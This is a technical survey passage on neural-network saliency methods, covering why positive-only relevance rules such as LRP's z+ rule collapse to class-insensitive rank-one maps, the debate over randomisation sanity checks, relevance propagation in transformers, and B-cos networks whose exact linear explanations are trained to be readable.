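For a given picture, each step of the $z^+$ rule is a matrix multiplication. Let $Z_l$ be the matrix for layer $l$, with the fraction $z^+_{ij}/\sum_k z^+_{kj}$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The saliency map of class $c$ is then

$$r_c=Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_L\,v_c ,$$

where $v_c$ has the score of class $c$ in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. None of these matrices has a negative entry, and each column sums to 1. Every column of $Z_1Z_2$ is therefore a weighted average of the columns of $Z_1$, and it must lie in the cone that they span. Each further layer averages again, so the cone can only narrow.

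A matrix with all positive entries shows how fast this can happen:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad B^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad B^3=\begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine between the two columns is 0.8 after one layer, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three. If one class starts from $(1,0)$ and another from $(0,1)$, three such layers give them the maps $(14,13)$ and $(13,14)$. Ten layers give $(29525,29524)$ and $(29524,29525)$.

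Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Let $A_1,A_2,\dots$ be an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that have bounded sizes, fit together for multiplication and have no zero columns. Suppose the sequence has a limit (one for each matrix size, if the sizes vary), and the limit has no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. Then the product $A_1A_2\cdots A_n$ tends to a rank-one matrix, $c\,\gamma^\top$. The result concerns the direction of the columns. Their length grows without limit in the example, but it can't under the $z^+$ rule, because there the columns always sum to 1.

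The proof follows the widest angle in the cone. Let $s_n$ be its cosine, which is the smallest cosine between any two columns of the product so far. Scale those columns to length one and call them $v_i$. Two columns of the next product are combinations of them with non-negative weights $a_i$ and $b_j$, and the cosine between these combinations is

$$\frac{\sum_{ij}a_ib_j\,v_i\cdot v_j}{\big\|\sum_i a_iv_i\big\|\,\big\|\sum_j b_jv_j\big\|}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_{ij}a_ib_j\,v_i\cdot v_j}{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)\big(\sum_j b_j\big)}\;\ge\;s_n .$$

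The first step is the triangle inequality. The second holds because every $v_i\cdot v_j$ is at least $s_n$ and no weight is negative. So $s_n$ never decreases, and since a cosine can't exceed 1, it converges. Sixt and colleagues show that if its limit were below 1, $s_n$ would have to grow by at least a fixed factor infinitely often, which is impossible. The only exceptions are the limits the theorem excludes.

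Perpendicular columns matter in image networks. Two non-negative columns are perpendicular only if they have no non-zero row in common, meaning that the two units take input from entirely different units below. In a convolution with a 1 × 1 kernel, units at different locations share no inputs, so the columns become alike only within each location. Larger kernels overlap, so the collapse spreads across the image, though more slowly than in dense layers, where every unit connects to every unit below.

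The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Products of non-negative matrices, even with half of each matrix's entries set to zero, approached rank one exponentially fast and reached the limit of floating-point precision after seven multiplications.

Once the lower layers multiply out to $c\,\gamma^\top$, any relevance vector $v$ that arrives from above becomes

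$$c\,\gamma^\top v=(\gamma^\top v)\,c .$$

The upper layers and the choice of class affect only the number $\gamma^\top v$, which sets the map's brightness and perhaps its sign. The usual normalisation removes the brightness. The direction $c$ still depends on the image, because the matrices contain the image's activations. A collapsed map can therefore follow an animal's outline closely but contain no information about why the network chose one species over another. Training a linear network on two classes also produces low rank, but there the remaining direction separates the classes.

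### Tests on trained networks

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already found, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, that maps for different classes were almost identical. They used the $z^+$ rule in all but the first layer of AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and made maps for each picture's three most likely classes and for a random group of ten others. For a picture with a zebra and an elephant, both animals were highlighted whichever class the map was for. Gu and colleagues attributed this to the pattern of active ReLUs and the max-pooling choices, which are the same for every class. But LRP-z uses the same pattern and does distinguish the classes, and in the three-input network every unit is active. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation and attribute the similarity to the convergence to rank one.

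They tested it on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, using 200 validation images. The methods included several versions of LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, which rely on the $z^+$ rule, PatternNet and the related PatternAttribution, and three methods that discard negative gradients: Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and RectGrad. The last three apply a ReLU during the backward pass, so no single matrix describes it and the theorem doesn't cover these methods.

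In the random-logit test, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. The methods that collapsed scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

The layer-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working down. The same methods gave similar maps even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a map, as the formula $(\gamma^\top v)\,c$ allows, so for the $z^+$ rule the original map was compared with both the new map and its inverted version, and the higher similarity was kept.

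The third measure, cosine similarity convergence, tests the backward pass directly. Sixt and colleagues left the network unchanged, started with two random relevance vectors at an upper layer, propagated both towards the input and computed the cosine between them at each layer. A rank-one matrix maps both vectors onto the same line. Every modified method except LRP-z and DeepLIFT reached a cosine of at least 0.99, although the αβ rule with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. With the $z^+$ rule, the median cosine was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network.

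In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues compute this cosine separately at each location, so it can be near 1 everywhere while the relevance still varies between locations according to class. The random-logit test can detect this variation because it compares whole maps.

Averages over classes can mislead too. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) found that the average distance between maps for two classes was larger for Deep Taylor than for Guided Backpropagation. The average was large because a class with a negative score got a map that was zero everywhere. When the two scores had the same sign, the maps were almost the same. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) also reports that propagating only positive quantities makes maps insensitive to class.

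People trusted the $z^+$ rule partly because it was derived from Deep Taylor Decomposition. This theory picks a nearby root point for each layer, usually one where the unit's output is zero, and explains the output by the difference between the input and the root point. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) shows that if each root point stays fixed within a linear region, the theory reduces to the gradient times a difference of inputs. If the root point moves with the input, its derivative also enters the result, and a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. The root point should also lie in the same linear region as the input, but in a small random network, one of the standard rules met a necessary condition for this in only 38.7% of cases.

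### How DeepLIFT mixes the signs

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to explain how a network's output differs from its output on a reference input, such as a black image. It replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with a multiplier, which is the unit's change in output divided by its change in input. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as derivatives do.

The function $g(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)-\operatorname{ReLU}(x-1)$ from the previous section shows the difference. At $x=3$ the frozen map is 0 and the bias accounts for the whole output of 1. With a reference of 0, each ReLU's input rises by 3, the first ReLU's output rises by 3, and the second's rises by 2. The combined multiplier is therefore $1-\tfrac23=\tfrac13$, and the contribution of $x$ is $3\cdot\tfrac13=1$, the entire output.

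What prevents the collapse is the rule for linear layers. DeepLIFT can keep two multipliers for each unit, $m^+$ for the positive part of its change and $m^-$ for the negative part. Let $W^+$ and $W^-$ be the signed parts of the weight matrix. For units that are above their reference value, the backward step is

$$m=(W^+)^\top m^+ + (W^-)^\top m^- .$$

If the weight between two units is negative, a rise in the lower unit causes a fall in the higher one, so that path has to use the higher unit's multiplier for falls. Units below their reference use the same rule with $m^+$ and $m^-$ swapped. If the two multipliers are equal, as they are with the ratio above, the formula reduces to $W^\top m$, an ordinary backward step that keeps the signs of the weights.

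Sixt and colleagues then removed the mixing in an ablation where $m^+$ passes back only through $W^+$, and $m^-$ only through $W^-$. The $W^+$ chain is non-negative. The $W^-$ chain is also non-negative if its matrices are taken in pairs, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. The theory predicts that both chains collapse, and they did, at about the same speed as the $z^+$ rule. On ResNet-50, numerical errors spoiled the measurement in the earliest layers. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different methods, because the ablation changes only how the signs combine.

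### Negative entries do not always prevent collapse

Sixt and colleagues conclude that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence. But negative entries alone aren't enough. Take

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^3=\begin{pmatrix}14&-13\\-13&14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine between the columns is −0.8, then −0.976, then −0.997. The columns approach opposite directions along one line, so the product again approaches a rank-one matrix. Two classes that start from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ end up with nearly the same map, apart from its sign. The columns of a rotation matrix, by contrast, stay perpendicular however many times the rotation is repeated.

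The channels explain the difference. $B$ and $S$ both have singular values 3 and 1. Each is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so the strong channel's output direction is also its input direction, and repeating the matrix feeds the strong channel into itself. After $n$ repetitions, the ratio between the channels is $3^n$. A rotation has two equal singular values, so neither channel gains on the other. Unequal singular values are harmless, too, if the next layer's channels compensate. The strong direction of $B$ is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which is the weak direction of $S$, and

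$$SB=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Repeating either matrix causes a collapse, but alternating them doesn't.

Positive entries rule out this kind of compensation. If a matrix has only positive entries, then by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the input and output directions of its strongest channel each have entries of a single sign. Any two such directions overlap, so the strong channel of one layer always feeds into the strong channel of the next. With mixed signs, the overlap can be large or small. A long product can still collapse, as products of the random matrices in Feng and colleagues' theorem do.

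PatternNet, which replaces the weights with patterns, was among the fastest methods to converge. Patterns can contain negative numbers, but the covariance step pulls them all towards the direction of greatest variance. In almost all of the VGG-16 pattern matrices, the largest singular value was more than six times the second largest.

PatternAttribution instead multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must collapse, so they measured how the strong channels of neighbouring layers line up. Combining neighbouring layers brought the two largest singular values closer together for the plain weights, but moved them further apart at some layers for PatternAttribution. They had only one set of patterns to measure, but the result fits the slower, still exponential convergence they observed.

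The αβ rule lies between the extremes. Let $p_j$ be unit $j$'s column of positive shares and $n_j$ its column of negative shares, each summing to 1. Since $\alpha=1+\beta$, the column that the rule uses is

$$\alpha p_j-\beta n_j=p_j+\beta\,(p_j-n_j).$$

The second term sums to zero, so $\beta$ doesn't change the total relevance, but a larger $\beta$ magnifies the positive and negative entries. This can keep the columns distinct, but it can also amplify noise from layer to layer. In the simulations, chains still converged when the weight on the negative parts was below 4. They also converged in the trained networks with the common choice $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$. Raising the values to $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier, and the convergence on ResNet-50 was still considerable.

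### Contrastive rules

Gu and colleagues' remedy was to subtract one map from another. Contrastive relevance propagation computes

$$\max(0,\;R-R_{\text{dual}}),$$

where $R$ is the map of the chosen class and $R_{\text{dual}}$ spreads the same score over all the other classes. In a second version, $R_{\text{dual}}$ comes from reversing the signs of the chosen class's final weights. In pictures with several animals, the difference highlighted the right one.

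In the three-input network, if propagation for class $b$ starts from class $a$'s score of 11, the map for class $b$ is $(5.94,1.10,3.96)$. Subtracting this from class $a$'s map, $(5.90,1.17,3.93)$, and removing the negative entries leaves about $(0,0.07,0)$. The contrast correctly identifies input 2, but the exact contributions to the difference between the scores are $(0,2,0)$. Contrastive propagation can recover only the class differences that remain after propagation through the layers, and if the product were exactly rank one, none would remain. Sixt and colleagues therefore accept that contrasts increase sensitivity to class, but not that they solve the convergence problem. They conclude the same about a contrastive version of Excitation Backpropagation, which introduces negative entries only in the final layer.

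Removing the negative entries creates another problem. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) constructs a small network in which the penalties from other classes cancel the relevance of the unit that matters, so the map assigns relevance to the wrong input.

Gu and colleagues also tested the maps by changing the pictures. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they replaced a 9 × 9 patch at the brightest point of each map with average pixel values and recorded how far the output for the correct class fell:

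| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| $z^+$ rule | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The contrast improves on the $z^+$ rule in both networks, though only slightly in VGG16. Guided Backpropagation does best there, although its maps hardly depend on the class. Most ImageNet pictures have one main object, so a method can do well by finding that object, regardless of the class being explained.

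### Composite rules and a benchmark with known answers

Another remedy is to use different rules in different layers. The composite rule applies LRP-z in the dense layers at the top of an image classifier and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes it as a suggested best practice for deep convolutional networks.

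The dense layers then keep their signs, and the maps respond to the class, but the convolutional layers still form a converging chain. According to Sixt and Landgraf, if the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 locations, the upper layers can brighten or darken the map on an 8 × 8 grid but can't change the detail inside each cell. Such a map may show which animal the network used, but not whether the ears or the fur texture counted. In ResNet-50, even this coarse control is in doubt, because average pooling passes the same gradient to every location and the late convolutions on a 7 × 7 grid mix most locations. The composite rule did not prevent global convergence there.

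*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) posed a more serious challenge to the theory. It uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects and questions about them, so the relevant object is known for each question. The $z^+$ rule highlighted that object particularly well, and the paper suggested that the collapse might matter only in much deeper networks.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to 93.5% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. Changing the question changed the map, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question did not visibly change it. Both results follow from the network's design, which combines a summary of the question with the image features before the final layers. The question therefore affects the activations in the lower matrices, but the layers above them determine the answer. As a result, a map can highlight the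 object the question is about without showing why the network answered "sphere" and not "cube".

### The dispute over randomisation tests

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) questions the evidence from layer randomisation, starting from its conflict with another kind of test. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly when the upper layers have random weights. But they clearly outperformed the gradient, the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of a picture and measured how much the prediction fell.

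One problem is the similarity measure, SSIM. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given averages and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. A method that returned new random noise each time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the network's weights. This helps gradient maps pass the test, because they resemble noise.

Randomising weights also leaves some of the network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, so a correct explanation should have stayed partly the same. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a randomised unit receives input from two equally large groups of units, and every activation in one group is at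 least ten times every activation in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the weaker group contributes more than a positive contribution from the stronger group is at most about 3%.

Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a map at all, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They also see no practical use that corresponds to randomising the top layers of a trained network. Sixt and Landgraf, however, describe one, which is retraining the final layers for a new task. The $z^+$ maps would stay the same, so they could not explain the new model.

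These objections weaken the layer-randomisation results more than the rest of the case. The random-logit test and cosine similarity convergence don't change the trained weights, and the theorem doesn't depend on SSIM. The success of LRP and Guided Backpropagation on blurred pictures is also compatible with a collapse, because blurring the main object lowers the score of the correct class, and a map that ignores the class can still highlight that object.

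### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose a different problem for relevance propagation. Their attention layers multiply a matrix of attention weights by a matrix of values, and both depend on the input, so a relevance rule has to divide the credit between them. Early versions handled only the attention blocks and left out the MLP blocks, the other main component, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

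Two methods are now common, CP-LRP and AttnLRP. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance to the values, so it treats the attention step as a frozen map. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax. Both use signed rules, so the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply to them, although signed chains can still collapse for other reasons. The theorem's argument does apply to attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention matrices. Softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so each multiplication takes an average, and repeated averaging tends to give every position the same map.

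*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in the equal split, which assigns relevance differently depending on how the network groups the factors of a product. For example, $y=x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the first split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which then divides into 6 and 6. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each, even though the function is the same. The paper reports the same dependence on grouping in small attention networks without a softmax, trained on handwritten digits.

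They judge explanations by leave-one-out scores, the change in output when one input is removed. On BERT, a language model fine-tuned here to classify review sentiment, CP-LRP matched these scores more closely than AttnLRP, mainly because of the middle and late layers. AttnLRP's treatment could be more helpful in earlier layers, and it does better on tests that insert or delete many inputs in order of relevance. Leave-one-out isn't a neutral standard either. In the example, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so the three scores add up to 72, and no way of dividing the actual output among the inputs can match them.

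AttnLRP has nevertheless become a common choice. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes its version as the input times a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass through a chain of altered Jacobians. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs relevance propagation on the computation graph that standard software already builds for training, so it needs no separate implementation for each architecture. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's relevance scores during inference to reduce false statements by models that process both images and text.

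*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to the failures of language models on realistic benchmarks. It propagates the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens back to the input. AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance from layer to layer, but the paper uses it because its attributions are more faithful than those of the alternatives. The paper takes the difference before the backward pass and uses rules that keep its sign, whereas Gu and colleagues' method subtracts two maps after negative contributions have been lost.

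## B-cos networks: training the matrix to be readable

Changing the backward rule produced cleaner maps, but they were no longer exact and often no longer depended on the class being explained. The alternative is to keep the exact frozen map and change the network so that training makes the map readable. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) does this by replacing every linear unit with one that responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights.

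### The B-cos layer

An ordinary unit without a bias computes $w^\top x$, which is the length of the weights times the length of the input times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit first scales its weights to length one, written $\hat w$, and then multiplies the linear response by a power of the cosine:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^\top x\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

The output has the sign of the cosine and the size $\|x\|\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^B$. For an input of length 1, two units with different alignment give these outputs:

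| Cosine | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

With $B=1$ the units are linear, and the well-aligned unit responds three times as strongly as the other. With $B=2$ it responds nine times as strongly. The layer is nonlinear for any $B$ above 1, so the network doesn't need ReLUs.

### Collapsing the network

On a given input, each cosine is just a number that multiplies one row of the layer's weights. Layer $l$ with input $a_l$ therefore acts as the matrix

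$$\tilde W_l(a_l)=\operatorname{diag}\!\big(|\cos(a_l,\hat W_l)|^{B-1}\big)\,\hat W_l ,$$

where the cosine is taken with each row separately. A ReLU multiplies each row by 0 or 1, and a B-cos layer multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. The product of these matrices gives the scores:

$$f(x)=\tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x .$$

Row $c$ of $W(x)$ is the class explanation $e_c$. The layers have no biases, so the contributions $(e_c)_i\,x_i$ add up to the whole score.

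In a small example with $B=2$, the input is $x=(3,4)$ and two hidden units have weights $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(1,0)$. Their cosines with the input are 1 and 0.6. Scaling each weight vector by its cosine gives the rows of the first layer's matrix, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0.6,0)$, so the features are $(5,1.8)$. A class direction of $(1,0)$ has a cosine of 0.94 with these features, which gives a class score of 4.70. The explanation for this score is $(0.56,0.75)$, and the two input coordinates contribute 1.69 and 3.01 to it.

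This frozen map differs from the Jacobian because the cosines change with the input. For the second hidden unit, the frozen weights $(0.6,0)$ give contributions of 1.8 and 0. The gradient is $(0.98,-0.29)$, where the second entry is negative because raising input 2 turns the input vector away from the unit's weights. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2.95 and −1.15. Both pairs add up to the output of 1.8. The frozen map gives input 2 a contribution of zero because it holds the cosine fixed, even though setting that input to zero raises the output by two thirds, to 3.

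### Why training aligns the weights

A B-cos unit has weights of length one, so it can output at most $\|x\|$, and it reaches that maximum only if its weights point in the same direction as its input $x$. An ordinary unit can raise its output by growing its weights, but a B-cos unit has to align them with the input. A class score reaches its upper limit only if the units in every layer are aligned in this way, so training the network to give high scores to the right inputs pushes its weights towards those inputs.

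This works only if the loss function rewards high scores. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a network can do well with a low score for the correct class if the other scores are even lower. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele instead use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a high score for the correct class whatever the other scores are.

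They illustrate the effect with a cluster of points that a single unit must separate from another class. With $B=1$, the best weights change when the other class moves, but with a large $B$ they point at the cluster both before and after the move. In terms of the distractor example, B-cos training pushes the filter towards the pattern. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with Kindermans and colleagues' method, which estimates patterns after training.

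In the distractor example, the inputs were $(s+d,\,d)$ and the weights $(1,-1)$ recovered the signal $s$ perfectly. With those weights scaled to length one, a B-cos unit with $B=2$ outputs 0.5 when $s=1$ and there is no distractor. With $d=10$, the input is $(11,10)$, the cosine is only 0.05 and the output drops to 0.03. One unit can no longer cancel a strong distractor well, so there is less reason to put weight on the distractor, but the network also loses a solution that was perfect for a linear model.

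*B-cosification*, a 2024 paper by Arya, Rao and colleagues, casts doubt on part of the theory. Many B-cos networks now include normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's output and so cancel the effect of fixing the length of its weights. Arya and colleagues leave the weights at any length and get equally readable maps, so suppressing poorly aligned inputs seems to matter more than limiting the output. The strength of this suppression depends on $B$. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), which applies the layer to image generators, notes that when $B$ is large, a unit needs a cosine close to 1 to produce a sizeable output. At the usual $B=2$, a unit with a cosine of 0.3 still produces 9% of the maximum.

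### Testing whether a map is readable

The frozen map of a ReLU network without biases is just as exact but usually looks like noise. Exactness follows from the algebra but doesn't guarantee readability, which has to be measured.

The main measure is the grid pointing game. Böhle, Singh and colleagues take pictures that the network classifies correctly and with the most confidence, and combine nine from different classes into a 3 × 3 grid. For each class, they compute a map and measure the share of its positive contributions that falls on the picture of that class. An evenly spread map would score 11%. For transformers, they use 2 × 2 grids, where an even spread scores 25%, and process each grid one window at a time because attention across the whole grid would mix the pictures. They use 500 grids.

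The table compares each network's own map with Integrated Gradients, a standard method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the picture. All the networks classify ImageNet pictures. Figures are percentages, except the change in accuracy, which is in percentage points.

| B-cos network | Accuracy | Change from conventional | Own map | Integrated Gradients, same network | Integrated Gradients, conventional network |
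|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | −0.2 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6 | −0.8 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ResNext-50 | 75.6 | −2.0 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 27.1 |
| ConvNext-Tiny | 77.5 | −5.0 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ViT-Ti (transformer) | 60.0 | −10.3 | 69.8 | 57.6 | 39.8 |
| ViT-L with four convolutional layers first | 77.8 | −0.1 | 87.3 | 57.4 | 42.0 |

Even Integrated Gradients does better on the B-cos networks than on the conventional ones, so the training changes the network, not just how it is read. Attention rollout, which ignores the class, scores exactly 25% on the transformers. The gradient times the input also localises worse than the frozen map on B-cos networks. The two-unit example suggests this is because the gradient includes each input's effect on the cosines, which spreads positive and negative credit over inputs that the unit's weights ignore.

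The grid test measures whether a map highlights the right picture, but not whether it highlights the right part of that picture. A network that recognises ducks by the water around them could get a perfect score. Böhle, Singh and colleagues point out that the test also penalises some correct maps, because a neighbouring picture may contribute a little to the class score.

### The cost in accuracy

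Raising $B$ improves localisation but eventually lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks that keep the larger of two B-cos responses at each unit reached 93.8% with $B=1.25$, 93.2% with $B=2$ and 92.4% with $B=2.5$. On ImageNet, the loss of accuracy was small for most convolutional networks and for large transformers, but considerable for small transformers and ConvNext. Böhle, Singh and colleagues attribute the ConvNext result partly to a training procedure that ConvNext's designers had tuned for the original network.

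Their comparisons also qualify the earlier finding that networks lose little accuracy without biases. Eleven conventional ImageNet networks lost between 0.8 and 7.3 percentage points when trained without them. ResNet-101 lost the most, falling from 77.4% to 70.1%, while its B-cos version reached 76.3%. For a map that covers the whole score, a B-cos network can therefore sacrifice less accuracy than a conventional network trained without biases.

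The transformers do not quite reach that goal because they add a learned vector to each image patch to encode its position. The pixel contributions leave out any part of the score that comes from those vectors.

### What a lifelike picture leaves out

The published pictures of B-cos explanations are in colour and often look like the object. Producing them requires encoding each pixel as six numbers: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of them. Without the last three, black pixels would be all zeros and could never contribute. The ratios between the weights on each pair also determine the colour shown for the pixel. The pictures show only pixels whose total contribution to the class is positive, so they omit evidence against the class.

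Some of the resemblance between $W(x)$ and the input is built in, because a B-cos layer gives a row of weights more influence when that row looks like the input. The explanations for two similar dog breeds can both look like the dog in the picture without showing why the network chose one breed over the other. For uncertain predictions, Böhle, Singh and colleagues take the difference between the contribution maps of the two most likely classes, which shows where the evidence for them differs.

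They also found networks whose exact maps were hard to read. One ResNet-18, for example, had learned to use the edges of the picture in place of the missing biases. The edges added a large amount to every class, and the features of the object then subtracted from the wrong classes. The map for each class correctly highlighted the edges, although they did little to decide between classes. Subtracting the average explanation over all classes made the object visible again, much as centring removed the shared part of the explanations in the three-input network.

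Böhle, Singh and colleagues preferred to change the training. They set the target for each wrong class to $1/C$ instead of 0, where $C$ is the number of classes, and added a fixed offset so that a score of zero gives a probability of $1/C$. Training then no longer pushed the scores of wrong classes below zero, and the maps focused on the object.

Tests that change the input give some independent support. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) tests 23 attribution methods by deleting parts of a picture one at a time, using only altered pictures of a kind the network has learned to handle. Attributions for intrinsically explainable models, which include B-cos networks, scored much higher than those for standard models. The paper also found a trade-off across models between this score and accuracy.

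### Converting trained networks

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Arya and colleagues convert existing networks. A conventional network is a B-cos network with $B=1$, biases and unnormalised weights. They adapt its first layer to the six-number encoding without changing what the network computes, then set $B$ to 2, remove the biases and train further.

For ResNet-18, the frozen map scored 21.4% on the grid test before conversion and 87.6% after. A version that kept its biases scored 47.2% with about the same accuracy, so removing the biases made the map more readable as well as complete.

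Converted networks needed, on average, about a fifth of the training time to match the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, though the two largest transformers with convolutional layers trained no faster. Conversion raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 71.5%, possibly because of the additional training, but lowered a stronger ResNet-50's from 80.9% to 77.3%. The new map explains the converted network, whose weights and decisions may differ from the original's.

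Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images to text. When they explained the match between a whole image and a phrase such as "a photo of a cow", they got a diffuse map. The map became much sharper when they gave more weight to the image positions that best matched the phrase, but it then explained the reweighted score rather than CLIP's original one.

### Text and graphs

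Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, converted BERT and two related language models into B-cos classifiers with $B=1.5$. Accuracy fell by at most about 1 percentage point on news topics (AG News) and hate speech (HateXplain), and by 4.2 on film reviews (IMDB). To test the explanations, they masked the most important tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the average fall for BERT, in percentage points, when they masked from 10% to 90% of the tokens.

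| Explanation | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other method, conventional BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Best other method, B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos map, B-cos BERT | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The B-cos map does best on all three, but the middle row shows that about half the gain on news and two thirds on film reviews comes from changing the model. The rest comes from the explanation method. In a text version of the grid test, which joins passages from different classes, the B-cos map scored highest on news and hate speech. On film reviews it scored 70.3%, compared with 71.3% for the best method on conventional BERT.

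Five annotators also found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and agreed with them more. Agreement is a doubtful measure of an explanation's accuracy, since a correct explanation of a bad decision should seem wrong to people. The models did learn misleading associations. Of the HateXplain examples containing the word "black", 49% had a positive label. Conventional BERT gave a positive label to 53% of them, B-cos BERT to 57% with $B=1.5$ and to 74% with $B=2.5$. Strong alignment pressure makes the model rely on fewer tokens, which can strengthen a misleading association, though the clearer explanations may make the association easier to spot.

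Graph networks classify structures such as molecules, where each node is an atom. They repeatedly add up the features of each node's neighbours and transform the sum. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) uses B-cos layers for the transformation, and since addition is linear, the whole network still collapses into one matrix per input. In one test, the class depends on which two halogen atoms are attached to a benzene ring and where. The overlap between the eight atoms with the largest contributions and the eight that determine the class scored 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for Integrated Gradients on a conventional network.

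On two real chemistry datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73. It rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on handwritten digits, where the explanations also matched the known answer best. But that answer is every patch that isn't black, so a rule that marks patches by brightness alone would score perfectly.

Groß and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with a known answer. They argue that faithfulness to the network is guaranteed because the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. However, the unit with two complete but conflicting explanations shows that this guarantee covers only the sum, not what happens when an input changes.

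### Explaining the penultimate features

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) collapses only the layers before the classifier. The resulting matrix maps the pixels to the penultimate features and is the input-dependent counterpart of $A$. Each row shows which pixels produce one feature.

COMiX also replaces the classifier. It first finds the training image with the most similar features and uses its class as a provisional label. It then selects the features that carry the most information about that class, finds the training images with the closest value for each feature, and takes a vote among their labels. The explanation shows the pixels behind each feature in the new picture next to those in the training pictures, so that a person can see the resemblance. But the method matches only one number per feature, and regions that look quite different can produce the same number,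 so the resemblance needs to be checked in each case.

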